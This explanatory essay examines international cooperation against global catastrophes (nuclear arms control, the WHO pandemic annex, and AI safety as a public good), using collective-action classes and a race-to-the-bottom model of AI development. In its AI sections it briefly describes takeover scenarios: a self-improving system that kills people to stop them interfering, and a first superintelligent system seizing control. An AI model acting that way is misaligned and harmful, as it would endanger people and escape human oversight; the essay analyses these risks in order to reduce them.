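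On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits on nuclear arsenals in their joint statement. The statement also had no timetable, and Putin said it wouldn't force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Today reported that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But on the same day Trump told Fox News that the Chinese wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons first, which he said was hard for him to do.

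The three leaders also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had declared in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 declaration with helping to prepare the way for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a category of missiles and a 1991 treaty that cut strategic weapons. But the five recognised nuclear powers made the same declaration in January 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. The 1987 treaty worked because both governments wanted the cuts and let inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed.

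## Risks that need several kinds of cooperation at once: pandemics and advanced AI

Arms control lowers the chance that a nuclear war starts. If one did start, governments could try to stop it from escalating, and survivors could try to grow enough food during a nuclear winter. Each of these tasks needs a different group of countries to cooperate, so a single catastrophe can have several minimum coalitions.

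### Three layers of defence

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, described three layers of protection. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild. Let *c* be the probability that a threat gets past prevention, *g* the probability that the resulting catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The probability of extinction is

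*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

If *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, then *p* is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves *p*, so cutting *e* by 2.5 percentage points reduces *p* as much as cutting *c* by five. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability a given budget could halve the most times. A large asteroid impact does global damage almost at once, so *g* is close to 100% and hard to reduce, and money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food. For most risks, a large enough budget should cover all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one of them soon run out.

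Each layer can follow its own aggregation rule. If preventing some risk requires all 193 members of the United Nations to cooperate, but one country could halve *g* by itself, that country can halve the risk of extinction without waiting for the other 192.

But the layers don't protect the same people. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is *c* × *g*, or 2%. Halving *c* or *g* reduces it to 1%, but halving *e* leaves it at 2%, and most people might still die. Voters who care mainly about their own survival therefore have little reason to pay for resilience, as with bunkers.

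Resilience looks like a best-shot good, since humanity survives if any one group does. If three isolated populations each had an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance of losing all of them would be 12.5%. But countries' chances may not be independent, because the survival of one may depend on how others fare. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of research on threats from nuclear war to volcanic eruptions and pandemics, found nowhere on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Australia did best, but it still needs continued trade and international cooperation.

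The formula also makes it easy to overlook that the layers can fail together. A regional war could damage the cooperation that all three depend on. Suppose *c*, *g* and *e* are each 10% when relations between countries are good and 30% when they are bad, and that good and bad relations are equally likely. Multiplying the three averages of 20% gives a risk of 0.8%, but the true average risk is 1.4%, almost all of it from periods of bad relations. A good relationship between the great powers may therefore be worth more than its effect on any single layer suggests.

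### Finding, treating and slowing a pandemic

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an engineered virus released by terrorists as a cascading risk, because the damage grows over many steps and each step gives people a chance to respond. A quick response does far more good than a slow one, and it depends on early detection, vaccines and measures to slow the spread. At first sight, early detection is a weakest-link good, vaccines are a best-shot good, and slowing the spread is a summation good. Covid-19 never threatened human survival, but it is a useful test of those labels.

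Vaccine development was the part of the Covid-19 response that came closest to a best-shot good, where the most successful effort determines how much everyone benefits. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December. A few companies did the research for everybody, although rich countries got most of the early doses. Strictly, this was a better-shot good, because several vaccines were useful and not only the best one.

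Early detection depends less on the country with the weakest health system than on how well the country where an outbreak starts detects and reports it, and nobody knows in advance which country that will be. COVID-19 was first reported in China, whose health system was far from the world's weakest. Health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, but Chinese authorities didn't confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, after it had reached other countries. Better surveillance elsewhere couldn't have recovered those weeks.

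Suppose a natural outbreak is equally likely to start in any of ten countries. Nine of them would catch it early 90% of the time, and the tenth only 10% of the time. The overall chance of catching it early is the average across the ten countries, 82%, so early detection is closer to a summation good. But a terrorist who can choose where to release a virus would pick the tenth country, which lowers the chance to 10% and makes early detection a weakest-link good.

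A country may also lose by reporting what it finds. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant, and within days many governments banned flights from southern Africa. Vaccinating against polio protects a country's own children, but announcing a new virus mainly helps other countries prepare. The country that announces it may lose trade and tourism, and better laboratories wouldn't remove that reason to stay silent.

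Slowing the spread is roughly a summation good, because every infection anywhere gives the virus another chance to travel or mutate. But New Zealand kept the virus out for long periods by closing its borders, much as a landowner might build a dike around their own land. Countries that couldn't do this depended more on other countries' efforts. WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years.

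### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

The idea responds to a failure in 2007, when Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu from WHO, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines its people couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system for sharing influenza viruses, but it doesn't cover other pathogens.

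The annex would link two goods that follow different rules. Countries where outbreaks begin would supply early detection, and countries with vaccine companies would supply doses in return. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement, reports the main terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

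Countries can't ratify the agreement, so it can't take effect, until they settle the annex on the sharing mechanism, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text, and that three more rounds will follow between January and March. The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

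The disagreements are about basic questions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September the negotiators were still discussing what a country must do after it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". He found the mood calm and thought positions were converging. But the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that month that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the agreement, according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*.

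An agreement on asteroids should be easier to reach before anyone knows where the next one will land. This kind of uncertainty helps less with pandemics, because governments already know which countries will have the vaccine factories, even if they don't know where the next pandemic will start. Each government can therefore predict which side of the bargain it will be on, and negotiates with that in mind.

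Detection needs most of the world to cooperate, but a handful of countries could supply most of the vaccines. For vaccine supply, losing one large producer therefore matters more than losing dozens of countries that make no vaccines. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine companies, left WHO in January 2026. Its companies might still sign contracts with WHO, but the annex hasn't yet defined which manufacturers count as participating.

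### Advanced AI under three labels

In 2016 Harack, writing on Vision of Earth, classed AI as a weakest-link problem, while AI Impacts classed technical safety as a best-shot problem and not seizing the benefits as a matter of mutual restraint. In March 2025 Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues divided the problem differently in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Harack is one of the paper's sixteen authors, though according to a note in it, they don't all agree with every point.

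Blomquist and colleagues use Barrett's first three classes. They class research breakthroughs as best-shot, including those in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Basic safety measures and monitoring are weakest-link, since every country where companies develop or use AI needs them. Developing standards for assessing safety is an aggregate effort, or what Harack calls summation.

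This last label is doubtful. They warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with lighter rules. If developers can move freely, safety depends on the laxest country, however much the others do. Writing the standards may be a summation good, but getting developers to follow them looks much more like a weakest-link good or mutual restraint.

Prevention matters especially for AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and then kills people to keep them from interfering with its goals. There would be little time to respond, and refuges would help less than they do against a virus because the system could deliberately look for survivors. Both *g* and *e* could then be close to 100%, so nearly all the protection would have to come from reducing *c*. Slower AI accidents would leave more time to respond, so protection against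 them would depend less on prevention.

### Safety knowledge and who uses it

A country that deflects an asteroid needs nothing further from the others. A laboratory that discovers how to make AI safe protects the world only if every developer whose systems could cause a catastrophe uses the discovery. Let *K* be the effectiveness of the best known method and *a*ᵢ how fully developer *i* applies it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If one unsafe developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, the world's safety is

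max(*K*₁, *K*₂, …, *K*ₙ) × min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ).

AI Impacts was right that safety knowledge is best-shot "in isolation", but safety also depends on adoption, which follows the weakest-link rule. Suppose the best method is 90% effective and the least careful developer applies half of it, so safety is 45%. Perfecting the method would raise safety only to 50%, while getting that developer to apply the whole method would raise it to 90%.

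AI Impacts expected that governments leading AI development would make a substantial attempt to solve the technical problem if they weren't racing. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that great powers might be a privileged group in Olson's sense, with reason to pay for safety whatever others do. But they add that great powers acting separately may also speed up the race between them.

Sharing the results is harder because safety research can also make AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better understanding of how a model works, for example, can help engineers both find dangerous behaviour and build a stronger model. A government might therefore keep a safety discovery from a rival, even though the rival would be less dangerous with it. The problem is smaller for tests, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms, which developers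 can share without revealing much, than for research on making systems reliable or on using AI to supervise other AI.

Blomquist and colleagues note that the countries with the most advanced AI are currently also strategic competitors. Countries outside this rivalry could still help by doing safety research and publishing it.

Some countries may struggle to adopt AI safety measures because they lack people who can test models properly. Training and money could fix this. Others may fear that safety rules will delay the economic benefits of AI. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, where developing countries won recognition of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A similar bargain for AI might offer poorer countries access to useful systems in return for adopting safety measures, much as the pandemic annex offers vaccines in return for sharing pathogens.

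### Is the least careful developer always decisive?

Calling this a weakest-link problem assumes that one careless developer can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are, which is plausible but not the only possibility. Suppose developer A has a 90% chance of building its system without causing a catastrophe, B an 80% chance and C a 30% chance.

| What happens | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Whose care matters |
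|---|---|---|
| A finishes first, and its system can stop the others from doing harm | 90% | A's |
| C finishes first, and nobody gets another chance | 30% | C's |
| All three finish, and each is a separate danger | 22% | Everyone's |

A common argument for the weakest-link label is that the first superintelligent system could take control before anyone could react. If so, it matters how careful the first developer is, and that developer may not be the least careful one. If superintelligence instead arrives gradually in many places, several systems could each be dangerous, and independent risks add up as they do with weapons programmes. Which scenario is right depends mainly on how fast AI improves and whether safe systems can defend against unsafe ones, neither of which can be determined from the economic classes.

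### A race to finish first

If how careful the first developer is matters most, competition is a serious worry, because a developer can save time by cutting back on safety. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoners' dilemma, in which a country hesitates to spend on safety while its rivals may be spending on offensive uses of AI.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the incentives of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *h*. They call *h* enmity, and it ranges from 0, where a team doesn't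 mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. The follower can expect just under *s* − *d* if it does this and (1 − *h*)*s* if it lets the leader win. It lets the leader win if

(1 − *h*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*h*.

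The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*h*, or 1 if *d*/*h* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 40%, because the follower would rather see a fairly safe rival win than win with a very dangerous system of its own.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when skills are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. With a maximum of 1, dropping all safety measures makes up for the largest possible difference in skill. With a maximum of 4, it makes up for only a quarter of the largest possible difference.

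| Maximum skill | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | 1 | 23% | 45% |

A race to develop advanced AI is more dangerous when more teams compete, because the top two are likely to be more closely matched. A small group of developers is therefore safer even before its members reach any agreement.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that, surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's skills. With two teams, a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if everybody's skill is public and zero if the teams don't know even their own skill. A team that can't tell how close the race is doesn't know how much safety it must give up to win, and a small cut in safety makes a disaster more likely while only slightly improving its chance of winning.

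This is consistent with the case for inspecting weapons programmes, because the information is different. Inspectors can reassure a country that its rival is keeping a promise, whereas teams in the race model learn how far ahead or behind they are. Two governments that want to make AI safer should therefore try to verify each other's safety measures without revealing exactly how capable their systems are. That may be difficult, because testing a system's safety usually reveals a lot about what it can do.

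The model leaves out much that could reduce the risk. In it, the teams can't negotiate or merge, customers can't refuse an unsafe product, and a single race decides the outcome. The model explains why a skilled developer that would prefer to be careful might not be, but it doesn't show that a real race must end badly.

### Standards that enforce themselves and standards that don't

Some AI standards fit Barrett's coordination class, such as a common format for reporting accidents or a common way of describing test results. Once other developers use a standard, using a different one only makes communication harder.

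A standard for how safe a model must be before release requires restraint, even if everyone calls it a standard, because meeting it takes time and a developer that ignores it while its rivals comply may gain a lead. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that AI could follow the path of aviation, where local and national safety rules grew into international ones. But crashes are visible and drive away the airline's own passengers, whereas skipping a test for catastrophic misuse may have no visible effect until a catastrophe happens.

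Shared measurements can still make restraint easier. Two governments can't verify each other's promises not to release dangerous models unless they agree on how to test for danger.

### Two countries or two hundred?

Harack's post left open whether averting the danger from AI requires every country or only "every major player". Very few countries would now need to cooperate on controlling who builds the most capable systems, because companies in the United States and China make almost all the leading models. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, and China about 15%. The catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

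The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

The United States and China could therefore both agree to hold back, or the United States and a few allies could use their control over chips to limit what everybody else builds. The second coalition wouldn't need China's consent, but it would do nothing to restrain American companies, so it is better suited to keeping the number of developers small than to making the existing ones careful. It would also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and the coalition would lose its power if China succeeded.

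Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the few companies and governments that can do most about it. Their worry is reasonable, because two countries currently have most of that ability, and the lack of an agreement among all 193 would be a poor excuse for them not to act.

How long the coalition stays small depends on what makes AI dangerous. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anybody can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the danger lies in using a model, for example to design a virus, a developer that keeps its model closed may delay the danger by only a few months. Once a model with that ability is openly released, its developer can't recall it, and safety depends on everybody who has the hardware to run it. Restraint therefore has to come from the companies that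 could release such models, while there are still few of them. The four-month estimate is an average across many abilities, so the delay for a particular dangerous one could be much longer or shorter.

The coalition for training models also grows, though more slowly. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in four years, even without cheaper chips. The estimate is rough, and its range of five to fourteen months would put the cost between about $1 million and $93 million. Even at the high end, many more companies and governments could afford it.

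If only the most capable system in the world is dangerous, the number of developers who need to cooperate may stay small, because staying in the lead has become increasingly expensive. If every system above some fixed level of capability is dangerous, the coalition will eventually have to include most of the world, as Harack feared. In that case, an agreement among today's leaders would mostly delay the danger, as partial restraint does with weapons programmes.

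### Restraint in 2026

AI Impacts hoped in 2016 that governments might develop a taboo against racing for superintelligence, like the one against using nuclear weapons, and support it with a treaty that required safety measures and spread the benefits fairly. It thought a taboo was possible if every power understood the dangers equally well. But there is no clear line between developing AI quickly and developing it too quickly, whereas everybody can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon. AI Impacts also assumed that governments would lead development, but so far companies have.

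One of those companies is Anthropic, maker of the Claude models. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise and, as Semafor reported, would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the race model behaves much like this. Suppose full safety would delay a company by a year and it is four months ahead. With an enmity of 1, it would choose a safety level of one-third, and it would need a twelve-month lead to choose full safety. With an enmity of 0.5, it would choose two-thirds and need a six-month lead for full safety.

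Anthropic's change is evidence against relying on one company's promises, but not that agreements can't work. A company that refuses to pause because rivals would overtake it might accept a pause that also bound them. It would then face a coordination problem, but if it would use its rivals' pause to get ahead, the problem would be enforcement. We can't tell from its policy which problem it faces.

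On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The signatories include most of the leading American developers, so the coalition is about the right size for American AI. The auditors could reassure each company that the others are keeping their promises. But the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and no Chinese company signed it. It also does not address the temptation in the race model to cut safety because a rival is close behind.

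Trump and Xi took a first step that same week by agreeing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. He was speaking on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

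These sensible measures strengthen different layers of defence. Shared testing methods help with prevention and are partly a coordination good, since both countries gain from knowing how to recognise a dangerous model. An incident channel helps with response if the incident unfolds slowly enough for a warning to be useful. It might also keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The race model gives another reason to favour these measures, because the two sides can discuss testing methods and accidents without revealing how far ahead they are.

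None of this requires either country to slow down. Bessent said they would go on competing, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump may mean that China would catch up if the United States held back. If so, he might change his mind if he could verify that China was holding back too. Or he may want the United States to stay ahead whatever China does. In that case, even a coalition of two is too large to form without penalties, and neither country has proposed any.

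## What the classification leaves out

Harack's classes sort risks by how many countries have to act, and Barrett's conditions for when countries will act assume that each one cares only about its own gains and losses. Many scholars of international relations think that governments also care about what their rivals get. For example, if the United States wants to stay ahead of China whatever China does, counting how many countries must cooperate on AI will not reveal this.

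### Staying ahead of a rival

*International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a post on the EA Forum by a doctoral student in international relations, explains why. Realists, the most pessimistic school in the field, start from the fact that no higher authority protects countries. Each country has to look after its own survival and can't be sure what the others intend. It therefore worries about relative gains, meaning how much it gets from a deal compared with its partner. Two countries negotiating cuts in nuclear weapons will each ask whether they are giving up more than the other.

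Suppose a government minds each unit its rival gains *k* times as much as it values a unit of its own gain. It accepts a deal only if its own gain is more than *k* times its rival's. If averting a catastrophe is worth 10 to each of two rivals, and doing so costs the first country 4 and the second 1, they net 6 and 9. The first country refuses if *k* is above two-thirds, even though the deal would leave it better off. If the second country pays the first 1.5, both net 7.5, and neither refuses unless it minds its rival's gain more than it values its own. New START set the same limits for the United States and Russia, as one would expect if each cared about the other's gains.

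Relative gains also make it harder for one country to supply a good alone. Barrett's condition *B*₁ > *C* becomes

*B*₁ > *C* + *kB*₂,

where *B*₂ is the benefit to the rival. If one payment of 4 protects both countries, the one that pays nets 6 and its rival gets 10 for nothing. The first country refuses to pay if *k* is above 0.6.

Taken literally, this condition gives absurd results for extinction. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if all lives count equally, its loss from a ten-kilometre asteroid would be about four times as large. An American government with a *k* above about a quarter would let the asteroid hit. No government would do this, because being ahead of a rival has no value if everyone is dead.

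Relative position matters much more when the catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose racing ahead with a dangerous technology gives a country a lead worth *L* but carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which it loses everything. If surviving is worth *V*, racing has an expected value of 0.99(*V* + *L*) and holding back is worth *V*, so the country holds back only if *V* is more than 99 times *L*. It may therefore race even though the catastrophe would be far worse than losing the lead, because it has a 99% chance of keeping the lead and avoiding the catastrophe.

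Other schools are more hopeful than the realists. Neoliberal institutionalists think that countries cooperate for shared benefits if they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, for example by linking an arms agreement to tariffs. Constructivists think that ideas and habits shape what countries want, so rivals can come to see each other as friends. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* draws on all three schools and advises researchers to look for measures that reduce countries' economic and military power as little as possible. This is good advice for telescopes and disease surveillance, but it doesn't help much when the dangerous technology is itself the source of power.

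### When governments disagree about the risk

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of two countries 1,000, and they can remove the risk only if both pay 4. If both put the risk at 1%, the programme is worth 10 to each, and they face a coordination problem that a treaty could solve. But suppose one government puts the risk at 1.7% and the other at 0.3%. The sceptical government thinks the programme is worth only 3, so it refuses to pay 4. The worried government would achieve nothing by paying alone, so it doesn't pay either. If the true risk is 1%, the average of the two estimates, each country has missed a net gain of 6, although neither tried to cheat, free ride or get ahead.

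Even if both governments put the risk at 1%, one will refuse to pay if it wrongly believes that the other is sceptical.

Disagreement about the risk does more harm in some classes than in others. If one payment were enough, the worried government would pay and the sceptic's opinion wouldn't matter. If each payment removed half the risk, the worried government would still pay, because removing half of a 1.7% risk is worth 8.5 to it. The sceptic wouldn't, so half the risk would remain. The outcome therefore depends on the most worried country for a best-shot good and on the least worried for a weakest-link good.

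The worried government could also pay the sceptic to join. It expects to net 13 if both take part, while the sceptic expects to lose only 1, so it could cover the sceptic's loss and keep most of its gain. But once worried governments start paying sceptics, every government has a reason to say it is sceptical.

Experts can disagree by far more than these two governments. Parson describes a dispute over a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared it might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A team at CERN put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, and a team at Brookhaven at no more than 1 in 500,000. In a world of eight billion people, those limits correspond to 16 and 16,000 expected deaths a year. Under other assumptions, the Brookhaven team's limit ranged from 1 in 50,000 to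 1 in 500 billion. Most experts thought the actual risk was vanishingly small. Brookhaven started the collider in 2000, and later work strengthened the case that the disaster was impossible.

Governments can also disagree when experts mostly don't. In his 2004 book, Posner reported an informal survey of the scientific literature on climate change, in which the consensus view outnumbered even mild scepticism by 53 to 2. Public debate, meanwhile, gave the impression of serious doubt. Parson adds that uncertainty about the climate is usually a reason to do more, because the outcome could be better than the best guess but could also be much worse. In the two-country example, a government that gave equal weight to the estimates of 0.3% and 1.7% would put the risk at 1% and pay.

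*Inequality in Collective Action Problems* excludes fundamental uncertainty about consequences from its definition of a collective action problem because such uncertainty doesn't result from strategic behaviour. This is reasonable in a theory of incentives, but governments need some agreement about the size of the risk before they can use the theory.

### Countries are neither single nor equal

If the fears about the collider had been right, everybody on Earth would have been in danger, yet one laboratory and the American government that funded it decided whether to switch it on. AI companies are in a similar position today. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) argues that a picture of governance that covers only the actions of states would be incomplete. It cites a 2017 survey of 45 projects in 30 countries that were trying to build high-level machine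 intelligence. Only 15 of the projects were directly involved in safety research. A government that had promised to make its country's AI safe would have needed several separate organisations to comply.

Harack's reason for counting countries is a fair reply, since governments can make laws for the companies and laboratories inside their borders, but it works less well for terrorists. All the formulas assume that everyone would rather avoid the catastrophe, but some people might want one. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to spread anthrax. How much a country helps to stop such a group depends on how good its police and laboratory security are. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups, but a weak government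 can sincerely support it and still fail to carry it out.

Governments also have to win votes at home, but the classification treats each country as a single player that either cooperates or doesn't. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate, where ratification needs a two-thirds majority, rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Non-governmental contacts can sometimes help when governments are stuck, though people outside government can't bind their countries to anything. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* gives the example of talks about AI between John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

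Countries also differ enormously in how much they matter. Political scientists who want to know how many parties really count in a parliament use a formula that gives large parties more weight, and the same formula works for countries. If *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ are their shares of whatever causes the danger, the effective number of countries is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but the United States and Russia have about 86% of the warheads, split fairly evenly. Weighted by warheads, the effective number of nuclear powers is about 2.7. This is a better guide than nine to how many countries have to agree on large cuts, but a worse guide to how many might start a nuclear war, because a country with a few dozen warheads could start one too.

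Some institutions already treat countries unequally. According to Rhodes and Kemp, only countries that can contribute to space missions can join the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which would discuss how to deflect an asteroid. Any UN member can join the UN committee on outer space, whose recommendations go to the General Assembly for approval. This arrangement lets capable countries plan and gives others a chance to object. Rhodes and Kemp worry more about what would happen if a major partner withdrew.

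### Who pays, who decides and whose catastrophe it is

A programme's class does not depend on how governments divide its cost. Suppose a programme that protects everyone costs $120 billion. If all 193 members of the United Nations paid the same, each would owe about $620 million, which is less than $2 per American and about $60,000 for each of the roughly ten thousand people in Tuvalu. If everyone in the world paid the same, each person would owe $15, which is trivial in Switzerland and a serious expense in Burundi. Governments could also divide the bill by income, by how much each country gains or by how much each did to create the danger.

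Economic models, such as those in Caparrós and Finus's work on unequal countries, can show which payments would keep countries in a treaty. But a payment that keeps an unwilling country in may reward it for a danger it did more than any other country to create.

Critics of the idea of global public goods think it hides such conflicts. Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, call it a rhetorical device rather than an analytical tool. They argue that a good usually looks public only if you describe it abstractly. Health seems non-rival because everyone can be healthy without making anyone else ill. But health care is rival and excludable, because a surgeon can't operate on two people at once and a hospital can turn patients away. Peace is supposed to be good for the whole world, but a peacekeeping mission helps one country or region. They also ask whose peace it is and on whose terms,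 since a government in power may like the resulting order much more than the minority that rebelled against it.

Long and Woolley also object that the concept joins two properties that usually occur separately. The problem with ocean fish and shared pastures is overuse. A patented seed design can serve any number of farmers, but its owner can keep them from using it, so the problem is underuse. Calling both kinds of goods public obscures the fact that they need opposite remedies. Even when the label fits, they argue, it identifies a collective action problem without solving it, because the governments that are supposed to step in can be as selfish and badly informed as anyone else.

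Long and Woolley's criticism of vague goods such as stability is convincing. It also applies to vaccine doses and places in refuges, but not to humanity's survival, which is both concrete and public. They advise analysing more specific problems separately. Barrett's classes partly do this, though they divide goods by how contributions combine, not by whether use is rival or excludable.

The same outcome can also be good for some people and bad for others. *Public goods and public bads* makes this point about climate protection, which economists usually assume benefits every country. A country with very cold winters might want a little warming that would ruin harvests elsewhere. Deneulin and Townsend (2007), in *Public Goods, Global Public Goods and the Common Good*, object to measuring wellbeing only person by person, because communities can also live well or badly. If the sea covered a small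 island country after everyone had moved abroad, a calculation based on the value of a statistical life would put the loss at zero.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, raise the same issue about existential risk itself. People disagree about what humanity's potential is, and therefore about what would count as losing it. They point out that Bostrom's original definition includes a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but technology stops advancing. A programme to prevent that future would be a public bad for anyone who would welcome it. Cremer and Kemp think that the people who study existential risk are unrepresentative, and that citizens should deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

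Values can even determine a risk's class. Cremer and Kemp criticise Toby Ord's *The Precipice* for recommending research on how to build AI safely rather than delaying or stopping its development. Such research is mostly a best-shot good, while a moratorium depends on mutual restraint. A government that wants the benefits of AI will prefer research, and so will see the risk as one that fewer countries need to cooperate to avert.

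Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the clearest cases. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would probably agree extinction is worth avoiding, so nobody needs a worldwide debate before looking for asteroids. But people who agree on the goal can still reject the means. Bostrom has argued that preventing some technological disasters could require surveillance of everybody. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian government could take over such a system. We can also know how many countries would have to adopt it without knowing whether they should.

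### One threat at a time

Harack sorts risks one by one, as most of the literature does. Cremer and Kemp think this is a poor way to study them. Researchers in climate science and disaster planning treat risk as the product of a hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and their response. An eruption far too small to count as a supervolcano could still be catastrophic if it hit critical infrastructure. Asking whether each hazard could kill everyone misses such combinations and favours speculative dangers for which somebody can tell a complete story.

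Classifying each hazard separately can also lead governments to reject useful protection. Rhodes and Kemp note that a large asteroid, a very large volcanic eruption and a nuclear winter would all cool the planet and damage infrastructure in similar ways. Suppose a food reserve costs a country 5 and provides a benefit of 2 against each of these hazards. A government that considers the hazards separately will reject the reserve three times. If it considers them together, the total benefit is 6 and it should build the reserve.

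Governments can answer this objection by applying the classification to measures instead of hazards. They would then classify deflecting an asteroid, preventing a nuclear war and storing food separately, and the food reserve would count as protection against all three hazards. Hazards still matter, because stored food would not stop an asteroid from hitting.

### How one good can create several problems

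A measure's class can also be a poor guide to how countries will behave. In *Aggregation technology of common goods and its strategic consequences* (2000), the political scientist Katharina Holzinger examined global warming, biodiversity and disputes over where to put unwanted facilities. She concluded that one attribute of a good, such as its aggregation rule, is seldom enough to predict what people do.

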